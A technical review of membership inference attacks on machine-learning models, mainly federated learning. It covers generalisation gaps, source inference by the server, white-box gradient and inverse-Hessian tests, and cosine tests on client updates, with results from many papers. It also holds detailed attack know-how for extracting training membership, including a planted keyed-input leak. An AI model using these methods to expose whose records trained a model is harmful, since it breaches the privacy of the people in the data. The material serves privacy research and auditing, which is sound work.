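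Attackers can do better if they know the typical size of a model's errors on training records and on new ones. If the model predicts a quantity and its errors follow a normal distribution, they can calculate which group a given error fits better. When errors on new records are typically twice as large, Yeom and colleagues' formula gives such an attacker an advantage of 0.32. The generalisation gap therefore sets a minimum for the best attacker's advantage, but not a maximum.

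The gap between a model's average loss on new records and on its training records is usually larger when the training dataset is small. The gap equals the average amount by which the loss on a training record would rise if the trainer replaced that record with another and trained again, because the original record would then be new to the model. In a large dataset, each record has less influence on the model, so replacing one usually changes the loss less.

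The hospitals' averages illustrate this. We can treat the average patient as a very simple model whose loss on any patient is the squared distance between that patient and the average, again counted in standard deviations. With 1,000 measurements, the average of D's 1,000 patients has an expected loss of 999 on those patients and 1,001 on new ones. The average of all 10,000 patients has expected losses of 999.9 and 1,000.1. The gap between the two losses is 2 for D and 0.2 for the pool, in each case twice the typical leakage score.

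### Local training widens the gap and averaging narrows it

In FedAvg, a client usually makes several passes through its data before it sends an update. Early in training, these passes mostly teach the model patterns that hold for all patients, so its loss falls on new patients as well as on D's. Later passes increasingly fit patterns that happen to hold only among D's 1,000 patients. This lowers the loss on D's patients but not on others, and may even raise it on others.

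We can use the simple model to follow the gap through a round. Suppose D receives a global model equal to the population mean, and each training step moves it 1% of the remaining distance towards the average of D's patients. One pass takes 20 steps, as in the original hospital example.

| Local passes | Distance covered | Gap in D's local model | Gap on D's patients after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
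| 1 | 18% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 63% | 1.27 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 87% | 1.73 | 0.17 |

The last column is a tenth of the one before it, because the server gives D's model a weight of one tenth and the other hospitals' updates contain nothing about D's patients. In a neural network the reduction doesn't match the weight exactly, but it happens for a similar reason. Patterns that hold by chance differ from hospital to hospital, so averaging partly cancels them and keeps the patterns the hospitals share. In the next round, D trains on the same patients again and its local gap reopens.

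An attacker's success should therefore depend on when they inspect the model, as it did in Pustozerova and Mayer's experiment with sequential training. Pustozerova and Mayer did not average models, but the other nodes' training had a similar diluting effect.

### Asking which client held a record

If each local model overfits its own client's data, the server should be able to tell which client a record came from. *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an attack by a server that already knows the record was in some client's training data. The server computes the record's loss under every client's local model and picks the client with the lowest loss. The clients cannot notice the attack because the server follows the protocol throughout.

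Hu and colleagues justify the rule with a theorem. Under an assumption about how training produces parameters, a client is more likely to be the source the further its model's loss on the record falls below the loss expected from models that weren't trained on it. If all the local models have about the same loss on the record, the server can only guess which client is the source.

The experiments tested the attack on federations of ten clients, where guessing succeeds 10% of the time. They trained small networks for 20 rounds and used 100 test records from each client. The reported success rates are from the best round, averaged over five runs. The highest rate against FedAvg was 67.1%, on shopping records. The clients made only one local pass in that experiment, but their label mixes were very different (α = 0.1).

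That makes the 67.1% hard to interpret. Suppose one client holds most of the pictures of deer. Its model will have a low loss on any picture of a deer, including those it never trained on. An attacker could also name that client for every picture of a deer and often be right without looking at a model, so 10% is too low a baseline.

The experiments in which clients have nearly identical label mixes (α = 100) are better evidence about overfitting. The table shows how often the server identified the right client.

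| Dataset | 1 local pass | 5 local passes | 10 local passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.6% | 47.8% | 51.1% |
| Shopping records | 15.6% | 21.9% | 28.2% |
| Synthetic data | 19.2% | 19.7% | 18.9% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 12.1% | 12.8% | 13.5% |

Extra passes tripled the success rate on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference on the digits or the synthetic data. To see why, Hu and colleagues measured the local models' overfitting as the difference between each model's accuracy on its own training records and on a common test set. With more passes, this difference grew substantially only on CIFAR-10. This suggests that extra passes help the attacker mainly when they cause overfitting.

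More local training can even reduce the leak. When clients held very different mixes of digits, the attack's success rate fell from 58.4% with one local pass over the data to 42.3% with ten. Hu and colleagues suspect that longer training made the local models better at recognising other clients' digits, which made their losses more alike.

Averaging did not always remove the overfitting. In another set of experiments, with moderately different label mixes (α = 1) and ten local passes, the global CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 96.3% of its training pictures but only 70.1% of new ones. By Yeom and colleagues' theorem, anyone who can query that model can identify members with an advantage of 0.26. The global digit model scored 99.7% on its training pictures and 99.2% on new ones, so the same attack has an advantage of 0.005. The source attack on the local models succeeded 55.8% of the time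 for CIFAR-10 and 22.1% for the digits.

Hu and colleagues also tested FedMD, a method in which clients send only their models' predictions on a public dataset. The server trained an imitation of each client's model on these predictions and used the imitations' losses to infer which client held a training record. It was right between 15.1% and 20.5% of the time when clients had nearly identical label mixes, and up to 46.7% of the time when the mixes were very different. The FedAvg results come from different datasets, so comparing the two would reveal little about how much sharing parameters adds to the leakage.

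### Small datasets and large models

In *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration*, Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of small datasets from that of label skew by giving ten clients the same mix of labels but different amounts of data, typically 1,000 to 10,000 images. They used FedAvg to train networks of four sizes, from 30,000 to 1.6 million parameters, and repeated each experiment five times. They attacked each client's last local model with a simple loss test.

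Clients with less data leaked more at every model size. The correlation between the logarithm of a client's dataset size and the attack's advantage ranged from −0.57 to −0.87 on CIFAR-10 and from −0.54 to −0.90 on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, it was strongest for the largest network. Because the label mixes were the same, this is good evidence that small datasets leak more in their own right.

In Németh and colleagues' results, the attack also did better on average against larger models, although the paper describes this correlation as negative in places. Larger models probably leak more because a network with more parameters can fit more of the details of individual records.

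The main experiments averaged the results of three attacks, including a version of LiRA. On CIFAR-10, moving every client from a network of 30,000 parameters to one of 100,000 raised the attacks' advantage from 0.015 to 0.032. It also raised the global model's accuracy from 69.0% to 78.5%, so choosing the smaller network for privacy would mean a much less accurate model. Both networks leaked very little. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacks found 0.09% of members with the smaller network and 0.13% with the larger one, about the same as guessing.

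These results suggest that clients with little data should get small models. A heterogeneous federation allows this, because the server keeps a large network and some clients train only part of it. Németh and colleagues tested nine ways of choosing the parts. Two clients trained the full network of 100,000 parameters, and the eight clients with the least data trained parts with 30,000. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for three of these methods and ordinary FedAvg. An AUC of 50% is equivalent to random guessing.

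| Method | Attack AUC | Clients' accuracy | Server's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, all clients large | 52.7% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| FedAvg, all clients small | 51.6% | 68.8% | 69.0% |
| HeteroFL: small clients all train the same part | 52.3% | 69.2% | 77.8% |
| GFM: four groups, each with its own part | 51.8% | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| FDropout: a new random part for each client every round | 51.0% | 40.6% | 76.3% |

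With GFM, the server's model was nearly as accurate as the large network, while the clients leaked about as much as they would with small networks. FDropout leaked least, but its clients' models were also far less accurate, so part of the reduction may reflect how little they had learned. The benefit did not hold on every dataset. On handwriting data divided by writer, HeteroFL leaked more than FedAvg with large models on every client, even though most HeteroFL clients had small models.

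### Similar gaps, different leakage

Two models can overfit to a similar degree and still leak very different amounts. Nasr and colleagues attacked ResNet and DenseNet models trained on CIFAR100 that had similar generalisation gaps. Their white-box attack was 64.3% accurate on ResNet and 74.3% accurate on DenseNet.

The gap between training and test accuracy can account for only part of DenseNet's leak. The network classified 82% of new pictures correctly, so the gap was at most 18 percentage points. An attack that guesses "member" whenever the model classifies a picture correctly would therefore have an advantage of at most 0.18, or an accuracy of 59%. Nasr and colleagues' attack had an advantage of 0.49.

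They conclude that the generalisation gap is the wrong measure of what a white-box attacker can learn, and suggest that DenseNet memorised more because of its greater capacity (25.6 million parameters, against ResNet's 1.7 million). This fits the results of Németh and colleagues, but the two networks also differ in design, and comparing only two models can't show which difference mattered. Both were stand-alone models, so the contrast is a reason for caution about using the gap to measure leakage, whether or not the training is federated.

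A model can leak a lot about membership even when its average loss is only slightly lower on members than on non-members. In the hospital example, the average of D's 1,000 patients has an expected loss of 999 on D's patients and 1,001 on others. Individual patients' losses vary far more than that, with a standard deviation of about 45 if the measurements follow normal distributions. A test that uses only the loss would be right 50.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. The best test on the same average is right 69.1% of the time, because it checks whether the published average has moved from the population mean in the patient's direction, which removes most of the variation between patients. Shadow models serve a similar purpose for neural networks by estimating what the loss on a record would be if the model had not trained on it.

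Yeom and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, in which a dishonest developer plants a leak. For every training record, the developer uses a secret key to generate a meaningless extra input and a label for it, and adds both to the training data. An accomplice who knows the key can take any record, generate the same extra input and check whether the model returns the expected label. With ten classes and three keys, a non-member would pass all three checks by chance about once in a thousand times. The extra inputs hardly change the model's behaviour on ordinary records or its generalisation gap. When Yeom and colleagues tried this on image classifiers, the accomplice could recover membership whether or not the model overfitted, and the models lost very little accuracy. Honest training doesn't add such inputs, but the construction proves that a small generalisation gap does not guarantee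 a small leak.

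## What parameters and gradients reveal beyond a model's outputs

For the same finished model, the best white-box attack is at least as good as the best black-box attack, but researchers disagree about how much better it is. The difference matters because federated learning gives every participant the model's parameters, while many centralised developers sell only outputs.

### The trace that training leaves in the gradient

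An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute any record's gradient, which shows how to change each parameter so that the model fits that record better. After training, a model usually already fits its members (the records it was trained on) well, so their gradients tend to be small.

The last layer of a typical classifier shows why. It multiplies a list of features $h$ by weights and turns the results into a probability $p_c$ for each class $c$. With the standard loss, the gradient for the weight that links feature $j$ to class $c$ is

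$$(p_c - y_c)\,h_j,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a scan shows a tumour and the model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.70. The gradient for that class's weights is then −0.30 times the features. If more training on this scan raises the probability to 0.99, the gradient shrinks to −0.01 times the features. A similar scan from outside the training set may stay at 0.70.

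Training pushes only the average gradient towards zero. When a hospital's model is just the average of its patients' data, each patient's gradient stays large and the gradients cancel out. A large neural network has enough parameters to fit many records individually, so members' gradients shrink as well. Nasr and colleagues tracked the size of the last layer's gradients while a network trained on shopping records, and found that it fell for members but not for non-members.

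The number of values an attacker can see also matters. DenseNet has 100 outputs on CIFAR100 but 25.6 million parameters. Suppose membership shifts every value by a thousandth of a standard deviation, and the values are independent. The best membership test is then right 50.02% of the time with one value, 50.2% with 100 values and 69.1% with a million, because the small shifts add up.

Real gradients are far from independent, so this calculation shows only what is possible. In the last layer, each entry is a feature multiplied by an error, $p_c - y_c$, which a customer who sees the probabilities can also calculate. The gradient's overall size therefore adds little to what the outputs reveal. Any extra information must come from the features, the earlier layers or the pattern across entries.

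### What the 2019 experiments found

Nasr and colleagues first gave their attacker the outputs of a network's hidden layers, which added almost nothing. On AlexNet, the attack was 74.6% accurate with the final outputs, 74.1% with those of the layer before and 72.9% with those of the layer before that. Combining all three also gave 74.6%. Early layers pick out simple features that occur in any photograph, while later layers depend more on the particular training pictures.

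Gradients followed the same pattern. The attack's accuracy was 75.1% with the last layer's gradients and 72.6% with the fourth-from-last layer's gradients. Using the outputs and gradients of all the layers raised accuracy only to 75.18%.

The benefit of gradients varied greatly between models, as the attack accuracies in this table show.

| Target model | Black-box | Hidden-layer outputs | Gradients |
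|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas100 | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Purchase100 | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Nasr and colleagues give the black-box attack's accuracy on DenseNet as 67.7% in their table but 54.5% in their introduction. The lower figure would make the gain from gradients about 20 points instead of 6.6. The table's figure is more plausible, because guessing "member" whenever DenseNet classifies an example correctly would already be 59% accurate.

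AlexNet classified 99% of its training pictures and 44% of new ones correctly, so the simple guess would be 77.5% accurate, better than any of the attacks in the table. The attack networks evidently did not make full use of the information they had. Some of the gain from gradients may therefore come from making the attacker's learning problem easier rather than from information that the outputs lacked.

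These attackers also knew half of the training set. When Nasr and colleagues replaced that knowledge with a shadow model, the white-box attack's accuracy on DenseNet fell from 74.3% to 64.2%. *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues, 2023) studies one reason why shadow models work badly in white-box attacks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes. Two networks can therefore learn the same features in different positions, and an attacker who has learned from a shadow model which neurons to examine will then examine the wrong ones in the target.

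Cretu and colleagues found that the main cause was starting the shadow models from different random weights. Differences in the training data or the order of the batches had no noticeable effect. Rearranging the shadow models' neurons to match the target's improved the true positive rate on CIFAR-10 by 4.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. The rearrangement strongly helped attacks that used hidden-layer outputs, but only sometimes helped those that used gradients. An insider in federated learning may not need it, because they can start their shadow models from the same global model that the clients start from each round.

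### A proof that the loss is enough

While these experiments suggested that parameters help, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that under certain conditions they don't. Training involves chance, so the same records can produce many different sets of parameters. The proof assumes that the probability of ending up with parameters $\theta$ falls exponentially as the total loss on the training records $z_i$ rises:

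$$P(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \ell(\theta, z_i)\right).$$

This is a Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use for the energy of particles. The "temperature" $T$ sets how random the training is.

Now take one record, $z$, and hold the rest of the training set fixed. Let $p_0(\theta)$ be the probability density of the parameters when the trainer leaves $z$ out. Adding $z$ to the training set adds one term to the sum, which multiplies the density by $e^{-\ell(\theta,z)/T}$. After rescaling so that the total probability is 1, the density with $z$ included is

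$$p_1(\theta) = \frac{e^{-\ell(\theta,z)/T}\,p_0(\theta)}{\int e^{-\ell(t,z)/T}\,p_0(t)\,dt}.$$

The best test compares $p_1(\theta)$ with $p_0(\theta)$. When we divide one by the other, $p_0(\theta)$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{p_1(\theta)}{p_0(\theta)} = \frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta,z)}{T}, \qquad \tau(z) = -T\log\int e^{-\ell(t,z)/T}\,p_0(t)\,dt.$$

The parameters now appear only through the loss on $z$, which a black-box attacker may be able to see. The threshold $\tau(z)$ is roughly the typical loss on $z$ of models that never trained on it. If the threshold is 0.9, the target model's loss is 0.3 and $T$ is 0.2, the logarithm is 3. These parameters are then about 20 times as probable if $z$ was a member than if it wasn't, so an attacker who started at 50% should be 95% sure that it was.

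The threshold makes a large difference in the hospital example. The plain loss test on D's average was right only 50.9% of the time. If the attacker first subtracts each patient's squared distance from the population mean from the loss, the test is right 69.1% of the time, the same as the best test on the average itself. Much of the apparent advantage of seeing parameters can therefore come from adjusting for how unusual each record is, which an attacker can do with shadow models and without the target's parameters.

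The threshold depends on the other training records, so an attacker who doesn't know them has to average over the possibilities. The parameters could still help the attacker judge which possibilities are likely. Sablayrolles and colleagues could not calculate the threshold exactly, so they used approximations in their attacks.

Researchers still disagree about how much access to parameters and gradients helps membership inference in practice. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) studies only black-box attacks, partly on the grounds that they are nearly as effective as white-box ones. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues instead that visible gradients, weights or hidden-layer outputs allow stronger inference.

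### Why ordinary training escapes the proof

In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) object to the Boltzmann assumption. It suits a training method that adds carefully scaled noise to every step and shrinks the steps towards zero. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the steps don't shrink to zero, and the randomness comes from which records are in each batch.

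Suppose a model has two parameters and training has brought both close to the values with the lowest loss. The loss curves steeply in the first parameter, with a curvature of 100, and gently in the second, with a curvature of 1. Under a Boltzmann distribution, the second parameter would vary ten times as much between training runs, because moving it away from the minimum raises the loss much less. With SGD, the gradient is also noisier in the steep direction, which offsets the stronger pull back to the minimum. Under Suri and colleagues' formula, both parameters vary by about the same amount if the steps are small and there is no penalty on large weights.

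A shift of 0.1 in either parameter is then equally good evidence of what was in the training set. But it changes the training loss by 0.5 in the steep direction and by only 0.005 in the flat one. An attacker who looks only at the loss will therefore mostly miss the shift in the flat direction, while an attacker with the parameters can see both.

Suri and colleagues derived the best test for models trained this way. It uses the Hessian $H$, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Without a penalty on large weights, their score for a record $z$ is

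$$\frac{\ell(w,z)}{1+\mu} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{n} + 2\,u\cdot v\right), \qquad v = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(w,z), \quad u = H^{-1}\nabla L_0(w).$$

A higher score means $z$ is more likely to be a member. Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $n$ for the number of records and $L_0$ for the loss on the other training records. The learning rate $\lambda$ sets the size of the steps, and the momentum $\mu$ is the fraction of each step that carries over into the next.

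Multiplying a gradient by $H^{-1}$ converts it into a distance. The vector $u$ is how far the model's parameters lie from the best parameters for the other records, and adding $z$ to the training set would move those best parameters by $-v/n$. The bracket therefore measures whether the model is closer to the best parameters with $z$ or without it. If the best value of a single parameter is 1.00 without a patient's record and 1.02 with it, a published value of 1.03 suggests that the patient was a member, because it is closer to 1.02.

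Suri and colleagues argue, without a strict proof, that the whole score falls as the loss rises, which fits the usual link between low loss and membership. Although the loss has a plus sign, the terms in the bracket usually grow with it and outweigh it.

The result depends on three main assumptions. The loss must be approximately quadratic near its minimum, as in the two-parameter example. Training must have run long enough for the parameters to fluctuate steadily around that minimum. Removing one record must leave the Hessian and the minimum loss unchanged. Suri and colleagues expect this last assumption to hold for large datasets unless the record is an outlier, but outliers are often the easiest records to identify. The formula also breaks down if the minimum loss is exactly zero, and large networks can come close to zero loss.

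If the theorem's assumptions hold, the best membership test needs the gradients and the Hessian, so black-box access isn't enough. Suri and colleagues leave open how much accuracy a black-box attacker loses.

### The inverse-Hessian attack in practice

Suri and colleagues turned the score into the Inverse Hessian Attack and compared it with LiRA, the shadow-model test of Carlini and colleagues. They tested both on very small models: a network with 32 hidden neurons for shopping records, one with six for pictures of clothes, and a simple regression that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. LiRA used 127 shadow models for each target, while the new attack used none. The last two columns show the share of members each attack found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

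| Data | LiRA, AUC | Inverse Hessian, AUC | LiRA, members found | Inverse Hessian, members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Odd or even digits | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Clothes | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

The gain on shopping records is large. But LiRA did better on the digits, even though Suri and colleagues had chosen that task because its loss was likely to fit their quadratic assumption.

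The attack also assumes that the attacker knows every other record in the training set. Someone who knew 999 of hospital D's 1,000 patients could work out the last patient's record exactly from the published average. To check whether this knowledge explained their result, Suri and colleagues also ran a black-box attack with the same knowledge, training 100 shadow models for each target record. On a smaller set of shopping records, the black-box attack had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for their own attack.

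This suggests that the parameters helped, but the control is weak. A black-box attack that made good use of the other records should have done at least as well as ordinary LiRA, which had an AUC of 0.767 in the same comparison without knowing those records.

Testing parts of the score separately gives better evidence of where the signal comes from. On the smaller shopping dataset, the loss test had an AUC of 0.589. The two terms in the bracket together reached 0.779, and adding the loss raised this to 0.791. The term $u \cdot v$ contributed most, with an AUC of 0.704 alone.

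Computing that term requires the gradient of the other training records, and the attack weakens quickly if some of them are missing. An attacker who knew all of them found 19.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With a random 90% of them, the attacker found 4.2%, and with 80%, 1.6%. The method is therefore more useful to an auditor who works with the developer than to an outsider. A federated server doesn't normally have the clients' other records either, though the clients' updates carry some information about the missing gradient.

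Computing the Hessian is the other obstacle. The small shopping network has about 22,500 parameters, so its Hessian has about 500 million entries. Preparing it took 43 minutes, which was still less than the 192 minutes needed to train LiRA's shadow models. But the Hessian grows with the square of the number of parameters, so for DenseNet it would have about 660 trillion entries, or 2.6 petabytes at four bytes each.

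Approximations can avoid storing the whole Hessian. Suri and colleagues' version was almost as accurate as the exact calculation but took 85 seconds per record. *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025) tested two less demanding approximations in a different attack and found no significant difference between their results.

On a four-layer network, the Inverse Hessian Attack initially did much worse than LiRA, with an AUC of 0.691 compared with 0.843. Changing a constant that stabilises the calculation raised the attack's AUC to 0.768. It then found 12.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 9.1% for LiRA. However, an outside attacker would have no obvious way of knowing which constant to use.

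### Larger models

*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) presents a white-box attack that works on ordinary image networks. The attack builds on a theorem that, if certain networks continue training after they classify every training record correctly, their parameters approach a weighted sum of gradients, one from each training record. The attacker computes a gradient for each record in a large pool of candidates, then searches for the weights in the sum that best reproduce the model's parameters. A large weight suggests that the record was in the training data.

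Golbari and colleagues compared this attack with LiRA on ResNet-18, a widely used image network. In one case, the attacker knew how the developer had trained the model and had candidates from the same population as the training data. In the other, LiRA's shadow models used the wrong training settings, and most of the candidates came from other image collections. The table shows the share of members each attack found at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

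| Dataset | LiRA, well informed | ImpMIA, well informed | LiRA, poorly informed | ImpMIA, poorly informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.28% | 1.48% | 0.55% | 2.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.26% | 9.66% | 7.90% | 14.86% |
| CINIC-10 | 7.59% | 3.67% | 2.27% | 5.32% |

The black-box attack found two to four times as many members as the white-box attack, ImpMIA, when the attacker was well informed, but ImpMIA found more when the attacker was not. ImpMIA also works best when the pool contains most of the training set. When the pool contained only 10% of it, the two attacks found about the same share of members on CIFAR-10 (3.01% and 2.98%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%).

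A federated insider usually knows the training settings, because the server sets the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local passes. In that respect, the insider is closer to the well-informed attacker, for whom access to the parameters added least.

Golbari and colleagues also tested the size of the gradient alone. For a well-informed attacker on CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 0.61, against 0.59 for a simple loss test. Neither test identified more than 0.01% of members at the strict false positive rate. The last-layer formula would lead us to expect this, since the size of the gradient mostly depends on how wrong the outputs are.

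For language models, the evidence is less clear. *LUMIA* (2024) trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. On Wikipedia text, their AUC was 0.584, compared with 0.545 for the best of four attacks that used outputs. On GitHub code, it was 0.772, compared with 0.710. These gains are modest, and a classifier that learns from labelled examples may detect differences in wording between members and non-members that training did not cause.

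Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, attacked fine-tuned models with roughly one to four billion parameters. Their test takes one training step to make the model worse at a given question and answer, then measures how much the model's internal state changes. They report that it substantially outperformed attacks based on outputs. However, their non-members were facts from after the model's original training or questions paired with wrong answers, so a test could separate them from the members by detecting false or unfamiliar statements.

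*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such differences between members and non-members can matter. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups for wording and, where possible, for date and quality, then ran 18 attacks on language models with up to 32 billion parameters. None of the attacks had access to the weights or gradients, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. When the researchers deliberately used mismatched groups, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. White-box attacks on large language models would need to outperform black-box attacks in the same kind of matched test before their lead could be credited to the parameters.

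### How much of the federated excess comes from parameters

The table gives a rough calculation, in percentage points, based on the experiments of Nasr and colleagues. The first column shows how much more accurate the federated server's attack was than a black-box attack on a stand-alone model. The second shows how much having the parameters improved the accuracy of the stand-alone attack, and the third shows the difference between the two.

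| Target model | Server's lead over black-box | Gain from parameters | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, AlexNet | 10.9 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR100, DenseNet | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Texas100 | 3.4 | 5.3 | −1.9 |
| Purchase100 | 4.8 | 5.8 | −1.0 |

Access to one set of parameters accounts for about a twelfth of the server's lead on AlexNet, a little over half of it on DenseNet and all of it on the other two models. A passive client outperformed the black-box attacker only on DenseNet. Its lead there was 4.5 points, less than the 6.6 points gained from access to parameters.

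The split is approximate because the federated and stand-alone models had different amounts of training data and neither attacker fully used its information. A better black-box attack would lower the values in the second column, and a better white-box attack would raise them. The remaining ten points on AlexNet need another explanation.

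## What individual updates and repeated rounds reveal

Unlike someone who has only the finished model, a federated server can also see how a single client's training changed the parameters, and it sees many such changes, all computed from the same records.

### One client's change

A finished model mixes the effects of every client's records over every round. The server can undo most of that mixing by subtracting the global model it sent to hospital D from the local model D sent back. The difference is the change made by training on D's 1,000 patients in that round. Other hospitals and earlier rounds affect it only through the global model D started from, which the server knows.

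As McMahan and colleagues acknowledged, updates from some text models can reveal which words were in the training data. If a model stores a separate row of numbers for each word, only the rows for words in the batch have non-zero gradients. Bai and colleagues describe an attack by Melis and colleagues (2019) that uses this pattern. A client subtracts its own update from the change in the global model and checks whether the rows for a target text's words have changed. The attack worked with two parties and small batches, but larger batches produced many more false positives. As Zhao and colleagues point out, it assumes that clients send an update after every batch, whereas FedAvg clients usually process many batches first.

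Photographs and blood tests have no such rows, and each record can change almost every parameter. *Effective Passive Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Against Overparameterized Models* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2023) identifies a statistical pattern that attackers can use instead. In very large image networks that already work well on new data, the gradients of different records behave like independent random directions. These directions are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another), so one record's contribution can be distinguished from the rest.

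### The overlap between a record and an update

Li and colleagues' attacker reads the messages between the server and one client, and needs no private records to learn from. For a target record $z$, the attacker computes the gradient $g_z$ at the global model from the start of the round, then measures its overlap with the client's update by taking their inner product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The inner product is zero when the two vectors are at right angles.

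Suppose the client takes a single step on all $n$ of its records. Apart from the sign and the learning rate, its update $U$ is the average of their gradients, so

$$\langle U, g_z\rangle = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle g_i, g_z\rangle.$$

If $z$ is a member, one term in the sum is the inner product of $g_z$ with itself, which is its squared length, and the other terms are close to zero. If $z$ is not a member, all the terms are close to zero.

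The sum of a thousand terms close to zero can still be significant, so the attack depends on how close to zero they are. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation* (2023), which audits federated training using randomly chosen updates, relies on the fact that random directions in high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them (their inner product after scaling both to length 1) has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$.

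If hospital D trains a network with a million parameters on its n = 1,000 patients, and all the gradients have the same length, the cosine between the update and a member's gradient is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.032. For a non-member it is about 0, and in both cases the standard deviation is about 0.001. A member's cosine, though small, is therefore typically about 32 standard deviations above the average for non-members.

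In general, the separation is $\sqrt{d/n}$ standard deviations, the same as $\sqrt{m}$ for a typical patient with $d$ independent measurements.

One of the two tests that Li and colleagues derived from this flags a record if its cosine with the update is high enough. *FRIDA* (2024), which uses membership tests to catch clients that only pretend to train, describes this test as relying on a difference between two normal distributions of cosines, one for members and one for non-members.

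The other test subtracts the record's gradient from the update and checks whether the update gets shorter. Zhao and colleagues explain it with the rule that, for vectors at right angles, the squared length of a sum is the sum of the squared lengths. If a client's gradients are at right angles and have lengths 3, 2 and 1, the squared length of their sum is 14. Subtracting the first gradient reduces it to 5, while subtracting an unrelated gradient of length 2 raises it to 18. Unlike the cosine, this test requires the attacker to get the scale right. In an average over 1,000 records, each gradient has a weight of one thousandth, so subtracting a whole gradient would lengthen the update even for a member.

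### How well the cosine test works

*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the cosine test by comparing the target client's updates with those of other clients. The conference version, *FedMIA* (2025), also reports how the original tests performed. Unless stated otherwise, its experiments had ten clients with randomly divided data and ran for 300 rounds. The table shows the share of members that each test found at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The paper calls the two cosine tests Grad-Cosine, which appears to use one round, and Avg-Cosine, which appears to use the average over many.

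| Model and data | Loss | Loss over rounds | Cosine | Cosine averaged over rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.18% | 25.3% | 7.26% | 54.7% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.36% | 16.8% | 5.48% | 44.0% |
| AlexNet, skin photographs | 0.27% | 22.8% | 9.53% | 41.0% |
| ResNet18, skin photographs | 0.27% | 32.2% | 0.73% | 19.9% |
| Image generator, CIFAR-100 | 0.80% | 1.3% | 1.20% | 1.8% |

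For the first three classifiers, the cosine with an update found between 15 and 40 times as many members as the loss did. The gradient's direction seems to matter much more than its length, because a test that used only the length found 0.14% of members in the first row, barely more than guessing would.

Averaging over rounds raised the share of members that the cosine test found in the first row from 7.26% to 54.7%, but raised its AUC only from 0.78 to 0.85. If members' and non-members' scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a test with an AUC of 0.85 would find about 5% of members at this false positive rate. The cosine test found about ten times that share, so it must identify some members almost with certainty and do much worse on the rest.

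### Where near-orthogonality fails

Two records of the same class can have very similar gradients, at least in the last layer. By the last-layer formula, the inner product of their last-layer gradients is the inner product of their errors, $p-y$, times the inner product of their features, $h$. Suppose a model that distinguishes only "tumour" from "healthy" gives two tumour scans a probability of 0.70 each. Their errors are identical, so if the cosine between their features is 0.8, the cosine between their last-layer gradients is also 0.8. The gradient of a scan that D never held would then overlap strongly with D's update if D held many similar scans. For gradients to be nearly orthogonal, they must differ in the other layers, or the task must have many classes whose features differ.

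Gradients also share a direction when every record would change the model in the same way, which tends to happen early in training. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured the average cosine between the updates of 50 clients in each round, on several tasks. With FedAvg, the updates were nearly orthogonal. With FedSGD, where each client sends the average gradient of its records, the cosines were clearly larger, especially in the middle of training.

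These cosines are between clients, but they also carry information about records. Suppose all gradients have the same length and any two records' gradients have a cosine of only 0.01. If each client averages the gradients of 100 different records, the individual directions mostly cancel, the shared direction remains, and the cosine between two clients' averages is 0.50. Gradients that are almost orthogonal in pairs can therefore still have a common component that dominates an update. The attacker can subtract this component if it is the same for every client, but if it varies with the type of record, it adds noise unrelated to membership.

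Long local training also weakens the test, because the attacker compares Hospital D's whole update with a gradient computed at the start of the round. D takes 100 steps per round, and each step changes the parameters used to compute the next gradient. If a scan's error falls from −0.30 to −0.01 during the round, the scan changes the model much less in the last pass than in the first, and possibly in a different direction. In *FedMIA*, more local passes clearly strengthened a test based on the loss over rounds but did little for the averaged cosine test.

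A record is also harder to detect in an update when its own gradient is small. If its gradient is a tenth as long as the others, the separation in the example falls from 32 standard deviations to 3.2. Updates reveal most about the records that the model is still learning. Once the model fits a patient's record almost perfectly, that record hardly affects the next update, though its low loss may still reveal that it was used in training.

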